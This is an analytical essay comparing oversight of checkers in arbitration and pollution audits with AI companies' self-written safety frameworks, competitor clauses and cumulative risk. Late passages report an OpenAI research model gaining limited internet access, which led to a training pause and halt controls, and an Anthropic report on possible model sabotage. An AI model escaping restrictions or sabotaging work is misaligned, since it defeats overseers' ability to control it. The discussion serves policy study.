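| Domain names | Trademark owner | ICANN's three-part test | Owners' win rates across providers | Different kinds of cases |
| Consumer debt | Lender | The Forum's promise of neutrality | Alleged ties and sales pitches to lenders | No comparison with courts |
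| Credit ratings | Issuer, to a limited extent | The scale from AAA to D | Height and accuracy of ratings | Hidden differences between industries |
| Emissions tests | Car owner | The state's conditions for a pass | Pass rates, by number of rivals | Better upkeep of older cars |
| Pollution audits | Factory | Legal limits on emissions | False reports of compliance | Which part of the reform worked |

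In each market the checker earned its income, directly or indirectly, from the side that wanted a favourable result, and people who had no say in choosing the checker bore much of the harm from a wrong result. Where the standard loosened, it did so in individual decisions. A legislature that relaxes an emissions limit has to publish the new one, whereas a mechanic who passes a car that exceeds the limit leaves a record that looks like any other pass. The arbitral institutions, by contrast, rewrote their rules every few years in full view of their users.

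Gujarat also shows that audit safeguards can look strong on paper and still achieve little. The state already required auditors to requalify every two years, barred an audit firm from checking the same plant more than three years in a row, and threatened to disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

The size of the problem varies. In New York, one additional rival led to one extra pass per 80 failing cars, while in Gujarat more than a quarter of readings falsely showed compliance. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the effect of a single rival and the second is the total error in a whole system. But New York's stations also had less room to cheat, because a computer in the car supplied the result and the state inspected every station at least once in 2010. Letting the customer choose the checker seems to do the most damage where the checker has wide discretion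 and nobody repeats the work.

AI assessors currently decide which dangerous tasks to try, how hard to push the model and whether a borderline result counts as a pass. If AI companies keep choosing their own assessors, we should expect any weakening to appear first in these decisions, while the published standard stays just as strict. Some proposals would assign assessors at random, as in Gujarat. Even without random assignment, a standards body could have a second team repeat a random sample of assessments and publish how often the results differ.

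Such a sample would have to be fairly large. If a second team repeated 20 assessments and found 6 false passes, the best estimate of the false-pass rate would be 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Duflo and colleagues had more than 1,000 pairs of readings to compare. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a standards body would need to recheck individual tests within each assessment to approach that number.

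## What keeps quality up in arbitration

Both sides of a contract choose the arbitral institution, which is one reason institutions have avoided the quality problems of Gujarat's pollution auditors. But companies make that choice years before any dispute, often by reusing an old clause, so joint choice can't fully explain the difference. The most important other safeguard is the courts, which can annul an award or refuse to enforce it regardless of the institution's rules.

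### The New York Convention

Suppose the American seller refuses to pay the $6 million that the Zambian buyer won over the mining equipment. The arbitrators can't seize the seller's bank account, so the buyer goes to a US court under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty. The buyer has to supply only the award and the arbitration agreement, according to the overview *United Nations Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*. The court must enforce the award unless one of the grounds for refusal in Article V applies. The table paraphrases these grounds from the English statute that puts them into effect, which Knowles (2023) reprints in *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd*.

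| Ground for refusal | How it might arise over the mining equipment | Who can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid | Someone forged the seller's signature | Seller |
| A party had no proper notice or couldn't present its case | The arbitrators refused to hear the seller's only engineer | Seller |
| The award goes beyond what the parties agreed to arbitrate | It also covers trucks sold under a contract with no arbitration clause | Seller |
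| The appointments or procedure broke the parties' agreement | The buyer picked all three arbitrators | Seller |
| The award isn't binding yet, or a court at the seat has annulled or suspended it | An English court has annulled it | Seller |
| The law doesn't allow arbitration of the subject | The award decides a question that US law reserves for courts | Seller or court |
| Enforcement would violate public policy | The buyer bribed an arbitrator | Seller or court |

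The list is complete, and the seller has to prove any ground it relies on. In its guide for judges, ICCA, an international body of arbitration specialists, calls both points key features of the treaty. UNCTAD's *Recognition and Enforcement of Arbitral Awards* adds that a court can apply the last two grounds on its own initiative. A court cannot refuse enforcement because the arbitrators misread the contract or believed the wrong expert.

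An arbitral institution depends on this treaty because its customers want awards they can collect. Even losing parties who pay voluntarily presumably do so because they expect to lose in court. If courts had a record of refusing to enforce 30% of an institution's awards, the buyer's $6 million award would be worth about $4.2 million before legal fees, and the seller could hold out for a discount. Lawyers would then have good reason to name another institution in their next contract. Vienna's refusal to add emergency arbitrators suggests that concern about enforcement affects which rules institutions adopt.

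Refusal is a real risk once a case reaches court, where about a quarter of the foreign awards in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's count had problems. But even a careful institution can have an award refused because of something an arbitrator or a party did. Lawyers would need each institution's refusal rate over many cases to tell whether it was administering cases badly or was just unlucky.

### Annulment at the seat

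The seller can ask an English court to annul the award, normally within 28 days, without waiting for the buyer to pursue the seller's assets. It could argue that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction (section 67 of the Arbitration Act 1996) or that there was a serious irregularity (section 68). Section 69 allows some appeals on points of English law, but that won't help our seller, because New York law governs its contract.

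Under section 68, the seller must show an irregularity of a kind listed in the statute, such as arbitrators exceeding their powers or failing to deal with an issue. It must also show that the irregularity caused it substantial injustice. The committee behind the Act called the section a "long stop" for extreme cases. A party loses the right to object if it kept quiet during the arbitration about a problem it knew of or could have discovered with reasonable diligence.

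A party that challenges an award pays its own lawyers and risks paying the other side's. The court can also order it to provide security for those costs, or to pay the disputed money into court while the challenge is pending. Annulment helps the challenger more than successfully resisting enforcement in one country, because courts elsewhere may then refuse to enforce the award under the New York Convention, though they don't have to.

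Challenges to arbitration awards in England are common but seldom succeed. CMS's *England many attempts not many successes* counts a record 113 challenges in the 2023/24 court year, 59% more than the year before, and finds no correlation between the number of challenges and the number that succeed. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Arbitration Act 1996*, the success rate under sections 67 and 68 has stayed around 5% for years. For applications filed in 2020/21, A&O Shearman's *Commercial Court reveals surge in arbitration-related claims* reports success rates of 6% under section 67, 4% under section 68 and 5% under section 69.

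Hicks (2026), in *Statistics for Arbitration Act applications & two successful challenges under Section 68*, reports newer figures for section 67. Of 21 applications in 2024/25, one had succeeded, seven had failed, the applicant had dropped one, and 12 were still pending. One in 21 is therefore misleadingly low as a success rate, and the rate among decided applications, one in eight, rests on too few cases to be reliable.

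Kluwer Arbitration Blog's international count implies that about 23% of attempts to annul an award succeed, several times the English rate. Part of the gap may arise because the English figures include every application filed, even hopeless ones that a judge dismisses without a hearing, while the international count uses court judgments. English judges also apply a very strict test.

A 5% success rate for challenges to awards could mean that arbitrators seldom make serious mistakes, or that most of their mistakes are not grounds for annulment. Court review may help most in cases that never reach court, because arbitrators who know that a judge could annul their award have a reason to hear both sides properly. Belgium removed this check for foreign parties in 1985 and later restored it.

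### The ICC's review of draft awards

The ICC reads every draft award before the arbitrators sign it, so this check doesn't depend on anyone complaining. The parties pay for the review through the ICC's fee, and they wait longer for the award.

A careful reader can catch several of the defects listed in section 68, including issues the arbitrators forgot to decide, ambiguous orders and missing formalities. Suppose the arbitrators award the buyer 5% interest on its $6 million but don't say from what date. If the parties could reasonably disagree about the date by a year, $300,000 is in dispute, and the arbitrators can prevent that by adding one sentence. But a reader in Paris who has only the draft can't tell that a witness lied or that the arbitrators misunderstood how the gearbox works.

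Unlike court review, this check is run by one of the competitors, the ICC, which could drop it to save time or money. Rivals such as the LCIA do without it, but the ICC has a commercial reason to keep it as long as users believe it makes awards safer. Comparing how often English courts annul ICC and LCIA awards would be a reasonable first test of that belief, though the two institutions handle different disputes.

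### The reputation of arbitrators

Arbitrators depend on lawyers for repeat appointments. A large law firm that has watched an arbitrator miss deadlines or ignore the evidence can easily choose someone else next time. Arbitrators can therefore lose work over faults that would not lead a court to annul their awards. Bang and Hwang (2025), in *Party Autonomy and the Market for Arbitrators*, cite a Singapore case in which an arbitrator took more than ten years to issue an award. The Court of Appeal called the delay "grossly inordinate" but did not consider it sufficient reason to annul the award. In another case, the same court did uphold an annulment, because the arbitrator had excluded all of the buyer's witness evidence.

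Brandon Bang and In Hyuk Hwang, lawyers in Korea, think reputation works badly for most users. Arbitrators and a small circle of repeat users know from experience who does good work, while everyone else relies on vague anecdotes. Judges hear cases in public and publish their decisions, which a higher court can usually correct. But most commercial arbitration awards are confidential, and an arbitrator removed from one case after a party's challenge can still sit in others. The law also protects arbitrators from most lawsuits by dissatisfied parties.

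Economists call the likely result adverse selection. Suppose two arbitrators would each earn $80,000 for the mining dispute, but one would spend 200 hours on it and the other 100. The first would earn $400 an hour and the second $800. If lawyers can't tell them apart, the careful arbitrator gets no extra appointments for the extra work. Some careful arbitrators will cut their hours, and others will leave for better-paid work.

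Bang and Hwang consider letting parties sue arbitrators for poor work but reject it, because arbitrators might then let the threat of a lawsuit influence their decisions. They would rather have institutions give users reliable information about arbitrators' performance. This seems the better remedy, though they support their diagnosis with examples and economic theory, not data on how well arbitrators perform. Institutions may also be reluctant to provide this information. The ICC's Court, for example, selects many arbitrators itself, so it would often be evaluating its own choices.

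A good reputation with those who appoint arbitrators isn't always a sign of quality. Bang and Hwang describe an arbitrator in Peru whom the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht had appointed in 17 arbitrations. He admitted taking bribes in return for unanimous decisions in the company's favour.

### How P&ID won $6.6 billion

One case tested these checks against deliberate fraud. In January 2010, Nigeria's oil minister signed a 20-year contract with Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a British Virgin Islands company with no assets and a handful of employees. Nigeria would supply natural gas for free, and P&ID would build a plant to separate the valuable liquids, keep them, and return the remaining gas for power stations. Nigeria never supplied any gas, and P&ID never built the plant.

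In 2012 P&ID started an arbitration in London and claimed about $6 billion in lost profits. Cranston (2020), in *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd*, describes how poorly Nigeria defended itself. It missed deadlines, and its list of disputed facts had six items and filled less than a page. In 2014 its attorney general told the president that there were no legal grounds to defend the claim. P&ID relied on a written statement by its chairman, Michael Quinn, who died before the hearing on liability, so nobody cross-examined him.

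In January 2017 the arbitrators ordered Nigeria to pay $6.6 billion, with Nigeria's nominee dissenting. Interest at 7% added roughly $460 million a year, and by 2023 Nigeria owed more than $11 billion.

The arbitrators didn't know that P&ID had bribed the legal director of Nigeria's petroleum ministry. Knowles later found that it had paid her $5,000 shortly before the contract and £5,000 about three months after. In his statement, Quinn claimed to explain how the contract came about but did not mention the bribes. During the arbitration P&ID paid her about another $4,900 to keep her quiet. It also received more than 40 of Nigeria's confidential legal documents and kept them, which let it monitor whether Nigeria had discovered the bribery.

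The arbitrators' reputations didn't help. Lord Hoffmann, one of Britain's best-known retired judges, presided, and Knowles described all three as of the greatest experience and standing. No one at an institution read the draft award, because the contract gave the ICC only the job of appointing the third arbitrator if the first two couldn't agree. An ICC reader might have questioned the reasoning on damages, but could hardly have spotted bribes that neither the arbitrators nor Nigeria's lawyers knew about.

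### How Nigeria overturned the award

Nigeria discovered the fraud outside the arbitration. In September 2019 its financial-crimes agency interviewed the former legal director, who revealed some of the payments. Nigeria learned of the first bribe only by obtaining documents through a court in New York. Mondaq's *Nigeria permitted to resist enforcement of arbitration award* notes that a US statute lets people involved in foreign lawsuits do this. In October 2021 a law firm that had acted for P&ID disclosed that the company held Nigeria's legal documents.

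The 28-day limit for a challenge had expired more than two years before the interview. The High Court had also converted the awards into an English judgment in 2019, according to A&O Shearman's *English High Court sets aside USD 11bn arbitral award against Nigeria*. Cranston still allowed a late challenge in September 2020 because Nigeria had shown a prima facie case of fraud.

After an eight-week trial in 2023, Knowles ruled for Nigeria, though he rejected much of its case. Nigeria argued that the bribes behind the contract were reason enough to annul the award, but he disagreed because the parties had left it to the arbitrators to settle disputes about the contract, including whether bribery had tainted it. He also found that P&ID had originally meant to perform the contract, so it had not planned the whole deal as a way to win an award.

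Nigeria succeeded because P&ID had deceived the arbitrators themselves. Quinn's misleading statement, the payments for silence and the use of Nigeria's legal documents were each a fraud by which P&ID obtained the awards. Nigeria also had to show substantial injustice, but only needed to prove that the outcome might well have been different without the fraud. If the arbitrators had known of the bribes, they would have had to consider whether Nigeria could escape the contract, and would have had reason to distrust the rest of Quinn's evidence.

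P&ID replied that Nigeria should have looked for bribery years earlier, because the contract was with an obscure offshore company in an industry where corruption was widespread. Knowles held that these warning signs did not oblige Nigeria to investigate bribery while P&ID was hiding it. If he had decided otherwise, Nigeria would have lost its right to object, even though he had found fraud.

English judges must normally send a defective award back to the arbitrators unless that would be inappropriate. The Law Gazette reports that in December 2023 the judge instead annulled the award, because P&ID's behaviour left no real prospect of justice if the arbitrators reconsidered the case.

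### Did the check work?

Annulment worked in the end, because Nigeria paid nothing on a fraudulent award. But Knowles wrote that he was "acutely conscious of how readily the outcome could have been different". A more careful fraudster might have avoided the two mistakes Knowles singled out and kept the award. P&ID's lawyer could have drafted Quinn's statement a little more cautiously, and the company could have returned Nigeria's documents.

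The challenge also took unusual resources. Hodge and Simler (2025), in *Process & Industrial Developments Limited v The Federal Republic of Nigeria*, put Nigeria's legal costs at £44.2 million before any assessment by the court. The expense was worthwhile for Nigeria because it was only about half a percent of the $11 billion the country owed, and P&ID has to pay at least part of the costs. Nigeria could also use its own police powers to question witnesses.

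Our seller has neither advantage. Suppose it suspects that the buyer bribed a witness, but investigating and challenging the award would cost $1 million and have a 10% chance of success. It would expect to save only $600,000, so it does better to pay the award. Annulment is therefore a much stronger defence against fraud in huge cases than in ordinary ones. The judgment in Nigeria's favour may still deter some fraud in smaller cases, since a dishonest winner can't be sure that the loser will do this calculation and give up.

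### What the checks miss

Courts protect the arbitration process but hardly test whether the arbitrators reached the right answer. If P&ID had bribed nobody and won in the same way, Nigeria would probably have had to pay billions to a company that had built nothing. P&ID's barrister argued that section 68 gives no remedy to a party whose honest lawyer handles the case badly, and Knowles called this "blunt and correct". The rule makes sense because parties choose arbitration partly to get a final decision, and a full appeal would give every loser a second trial.

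Except for the ICC's review, these checks also depend on somebody having a reason to complain. Two companies could stage a dispute to launder money, with one suing and the other agreeing to lose. The loser would pay promptly, and no judge would see the award. A court can refuse to enforce an award on public-policy grounds even if neither party asks, but only if someone brings the award to court. Allen reports that courts in several major countries, including the United States and France, increasingly apply this ground only to breaches of international public policy, even when an award conflicts with their own country's law. An AI safety rule that relied on complaints would have the same gap, because many of the people it protects would have no contract to sue under.

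Nigeria's citizens would have borne the cost of the P&ID award without any say in the arbitration. Their interests happened to match those of a government that wanted to fight. While the case was confidential, neither they nor the press could see how badly their lawyers and officials were handling it. Knowles asked whether arbitrations involving states should be more open, and whether the arbitrators should have intervened more when it was obvious that Nigeria's lawyers were getting no instructions. Intervening is awkward for arbitrators because helping one side makes them look biased to the other.

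### Arbitration and the courts left behind

Arbitration may also harm people who never use it if, as Allen argues, large companies that can avoid their country's courts stop pressing for better ones. His example is Egypt, which in 1994 adopted a law based on the Model Law and kept its reputation as an attractive place for arbitration even after the government intervened in the courts.

Before adoption, scores on Allen's rule-of-law index had moved in parallel in the countries that chose the Model Law and the similar countries he compared them with. Five years afterwards, adopters with weaker courts scored about 0.047 points lower than they otherwise would have, roughly 15% of a standard deviation. For comparison, Mexico's score varied between 0.5 and 0.65 over a decade. The gap grew partly because the adopters' scores fell and partly because the other countries' scores kept rising. Countries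 that already scored at least 0.8 showed no effect.

The parts of the index that fell most fit the explanation fairly well. Governments complied less with court rulings, and people found it harder to get justice through the courts, while measures of corruption hardly changed. Allen found in data from another source that contract enforcement improved even as broader legal institutions weakened, as we would expect if businesses gained and other court users lost. The results for judicial independence are mixed, with one source showing no effect and the other a decline. Allen didn't observe companies giving up on lobbying for better courts, so this step in the argument is an inference.

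Catherine Rogers and Christopher Drahozal expect arbitration to have some good effects on local institutions, according to the abstract of their study, which Graham (2019) reprints in *Does International Arbitration Enfeeble or Enhance Local Legal Institutions?* They argue that lawyers in developing countries support arbitration reforms to show that they understand the field and so win international work. The reforms come as ready-made packages that include norms about the rule of law. In the study's data, countries with more investment treaties and more claims from foreign investors have a weaker rule of law, but adopting the Model Law at least partly offsets this.

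The first finding doesn't show that treaties weaken courts, because a country with bad courts has more need to offer foreign investors an alternative, and those investors have more to complain about. The second finding conflicts more directly with Allen, whose evidence is somewhat stronger because he followed countries before and after they adopted the law. He also got a similar result when he used the laws of a country's export competitors to predict adoption, although they predicted it only moderately well. The harm he found is modest and limited to countries with weaker courts, and some lawyers in those countries may still have spread better practices in the way Rogers and Drahozal describe.

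Allen suggests that countries could promote arbitration and still give companies a stake in good local courts, for example by letting judges review the merits of awards or by requiring arbitrators to publish their awards. Few countries do either, and merits review would depart from the Model Law.

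## Judge the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves

No court can annul an AI company's decision to loosen its safety framework. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but each company decides how strict its framework is. The frameworks therefore show fairly directly what rule-makers do when little outside the competition maintains the quality of their rules. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued new versions in 2026. OpenAI added a second document to its framework and later changed its practice.

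### Nearly the same headings

In December 2025, METR compared twelve frameworks and checked each for nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a testing schedule, accountability measures, and a process for updates. It found 89 of a possible 108 (82%). The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine, while xAI's had six.

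xAI has since filled most of its gaps. In its version of 30 June, xAI (2026) promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and makes further development conditional on acceptable risk. On a generous reading, this adds a testing schedule and a condition for halting development, which would raise its score to eight.

Some of the wording has converged too. xAI describes one danger as "models with high manipulative capabilities potentially being misused", and the same words appear in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which came out ten weeks earlier. The two companies' definitions of weapons risk also match almost word for word, and METR quotes Google DeepMind's definition from a September 2025 version. xAI credits its terminology to the European Union's Code of Practice, so the law probably explains part of the similarity. But AI companies can also copy a rival's text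 as freely as arbitral institutions can.

In the same revision, xAI dropped its only numerical limits. Under the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The honesty limit was very weak, but anyone with the test questions could check both. A model that answered 12 of 200 restricted questions, for example, would fail even if xAI's managers thought it was safe. The June version requires only that the company find the risk acceptable, with a safety margin of unstated size. By METR's list, xAI's framework improved from six elements to eight, even though it no longer had any limits an outsider could check.

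### One risk in five frameworks

The table compares how strict the frameworks are about a single risk, that a model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It uses the newest framework found for each company: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the Google DeepMind and xAI documents already mentioned. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

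| Company | Threshold | Required safeguard | Who decides | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophe | Protections at least as strong as its current ones | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None for this risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with 2021 tools | Enough to "sufficiently" minimise the risk | Company leaders, who can reject their safety group's advice | No release until then |
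| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case, plus a named security level or one the company judges adequate | An unnamed "governance function" | No public release until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Meta, April 2026 | Could substantially contribute to weapons work by small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | No release until then |
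| xAI, June 2026 | No specific threshold | Refusal training, filters and other measures "as appropriate" | Nobody named | No development or release unless it finds the risk acceptable |

Four of the five thresholds depend on whether a model would help people who lack expert skills. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. These baselines are fixed, so a model doesn't look safer just because rivals have already released something equally dangerous.

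Anthropic makes the most concrete promise about safeguards. Its filters, which screen what users ask and what the model answers, must be at least as robust as the first such filters it deployed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each promise a result and decide for themselves whether they have achieved it. This approach can produce better safeguards than a fixed list when attackers keep changing their methods. It can also produce worse ones, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

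In every framework, the people who decide work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic goes slightly further than the others by also requiring approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, when a decision relies heavily on the risks rivals already pose. Factories in Gujarat, by contrast, had to hire someone else to measure their emissions.

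Counting promises to stop is a poor way to compare these frameworks, because it would implausibly rank xAI above Anthropic. xAI promises not to proceed with unacceptable risks but doesn't define them or name the person who decides. Anthropic doesn't promise to stop over this risk, but it commits to specific protections whatever its rivals do.

### Where companies became stricter

The most basic improvement in the frameworks is that more companies now have one. Google DeepMind was only the third leading company to adopt one, in May 2024, and by late 2025 twelve had done so.

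Companies have also applied burdensome safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of protections. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research nonprofit GovAI, notes that Anthropic was still working out whether the model had definitively passed the threshold for those protections. Anthropic could have used that uncertainty as a reason to delay them.

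However, Anthropic narrowed these protections eight days before switching them on. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard to know whether the company had changed its view of the risk or couldn't meet the old standard in time.

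Companies have sometimes done more than their frameworks required. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The company had judged the model to be below the threshold that required such an analysis, but was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that the model had reached it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also describes models that companies considered too dangerous to release without robust restrictions. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. Anthropic's July framework has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a company can show this kind of restraint without one.

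Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the new rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

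These pauses are the best evidence that a company will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence about frameworks, because an incident, not a capability threshold, prompted the September pause. That pause also lasted only 11 days, a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a finished model for months. And a model that escapes its restrictions threatens OpenAI's own computers and reputation first, so we would expect a company to be strict about such failures even if it cared little about outsiders.

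Two companies also raised their written standards in April 2026. Meta's high-risk threshold now covers any model that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, where before it covered only a model that would "uniquely" enable one. Meta can therefore no longer dismiss a danger because another model offers the same help. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version more rigorous, which is true of this threshold. Meta also added loss of control over AI systems to its list of risks and promised a safety report with each major release.

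Google DeepMind raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other groups without state backing. It also introduced a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review published on Substack, describes the update as an improvement but the new section on governance as thin. It also notes that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

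### What Anthropic removed in version 3.0

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised in its safety framework not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It then replaced the framework with version 3.0, a complete rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It doesn't commit to following those recommendations if its rivals don't.

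The difference is largest at the highest threshold, where AI could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and improve its search for ways around its safeguards. These measures would probably reduce the risk, but Anthropic could complete them all and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

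Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. The first is a collective action problem. If one company paused development to build safeguards while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The second reason is that nobody can specify years ahead which tests and controls a future model will need, so Anthropic now asks for convincing arguments instead of fixed lists.

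Version 3.0 also has merits. A promise that a company would break under pressure gives the public false comfort, and withdrawing it in advance is more honest. Anthropic also took on new duties to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Later revisions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to demand an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

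The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade AI companies. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks in general. The resulting index recommends that Anthropic reverse its change.

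The criticism of Meta is less convincing than the criticism of Anthropic. In its old text, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model if it could not mitigate the model's critical risks. The new text allows development to continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which should lead to the same decision if Meta applies it honestly.

Anthropic's old promise already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 reversed the default, and Anthropic now promises to delay a model at the highest threshold in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs.

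The reversal matters most when nobody knows much about a rival's safeguards. Suppose Anthropic has a model at the highest threshold and four rivals are close behind. Three have published good evidence of their safeguards and the fourth has published nothing. Under the old rules, Anthropic had to keep its promise unless it could show that a rival's conduct justified an exception. Under the new rules, the one secretive company is enough to free Anthropic from any duty to delay, because neither of the situations that create that duty applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, and version 3.1 made clear that it remains free to do so. But it was always free to pause, and the old promise was valuable because it required a pause unless an exception applied.

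The collective action argument is strongest for a long pause while careless rivals move ahead. OpenAI's pauses suggest that it is much weaker for a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise of short delays and made only long ones depend on what its rivals do.

Small revisions since then have tightened some commitments and loosened others. In July 2026 Anthropic began requiring itself to disclose, at a high level, each redaction in its public risk reports. It also reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. And it clarified that a model wouldn't count as dramatically accelerating progress if AI progress as a whole stayed at its usual speed. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI's help, and AI doubled it back to normal, Anthropic would not consider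 the threshold crossed.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards because a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues examined thirteen frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

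Anthropic's clause shows how such a provision can broaden. The 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version applied whenever a rival posed a serious risk because it had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

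OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, with stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim. Remaining more protective than the rival could still allow a large drop in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 on some scale and a rival's scored 2, OpenAI could in principle drop to 3.

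Google DeepMind sets fewer conditions. When deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, it can consider whether another public model is equally capable and less well protected. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if others apply the same level to similar models. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon's wording is vaguer and may not cover rival models.

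The argument for these clauses is quite strong in a simple case. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, a company that blocks the request prevents very little harm. It still pays for the safeguard, annoys legitimate users whose requests it blocks by mistake, and may lose customers to the rival. If careful companies shrink as a result, more people will use the careless rival's model.

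Williams and colleagues object that a company can rarely establish that it is in this simple case. It would have to know what the rival's model can do, but companies struggle to measure even their own models. It would also need to know how well the rival's safeguards work, but the rival may have good reasons to keep them secret. Then it would have to show that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk, which might not be true if the terrorist hasn't heard of the rival's model, finds it hard to use, or can do more with two models than with one. A company under commercial pressure may also be inclined to assume that its competitors' safeguards are weak.

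They also point out that the reasoning would seem strange in other industries. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation requires new systems to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. Comparing new systems with the best available ones raises standards, rather than lowering them to match the worst.

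Legal liability and reputation may deter companies from weakening their safeguards. A company that recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and later removed it would struggle to convince a court that the harm was unforeseeable. A reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff. Both deterrents depend on outsiders noticing the change, so OpenAI's duty to announce it is the most useful of its conditions.

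### How marginal risks add up

In a hypothetical case, one AI company releases a poorly protected model that carries a 1% yearly risk of disaster, and five rivals have equally capable models. If one rival relaxed its safeguards to match, it would add only 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk, because most of the people who would misuse its model could already use the first company's. Each rival calls that increase marginal and relaxes its safeguards.

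| Company | Risk it adds (points) | Total yearly risk | Increase over previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 1.0 | 1.0% | – |
| First follower | 0.3 | 1.3% | 30% |
| Second follower | 0.3 | 1.6% | 23% |
| Third follower | 0.3 | 1.9% | 19% |
| Fourth follower | 0.3 | 2.2% | 16% |
| Fifth follower | 0.3 | 2.5% | 14% |

The total reaches 2.5% even though no company has miscalculated. The five followers together added 1.5 points, more than the reckless rival did. Each step also looks smaller than the last, because every company compares its contribution with a total the others have already raised. Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. They distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one defector leads many companies to relax at once.

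The result depends heavily on how much the risks overlap. If nearly everyone who would misuse a follower's model would otherwise have used the rival's, each follower might add only 0.02 percentage points, for a total of 1.1%. The clause would then be fairly harmless. For accidents there may be no overlap, because each company's model can fail independently. If each of the six carried its own 1% risk, the total would be nearly 6%. A competitor clause is therefore easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control.

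A shared limit on total risk would stop the accumulation. With a limit of 1.5%, the first follower could relax its safeguards but the second could not. Someone would have to add up the risks and decide who may use the remaining allowance, and no single company can do that for its rivals.

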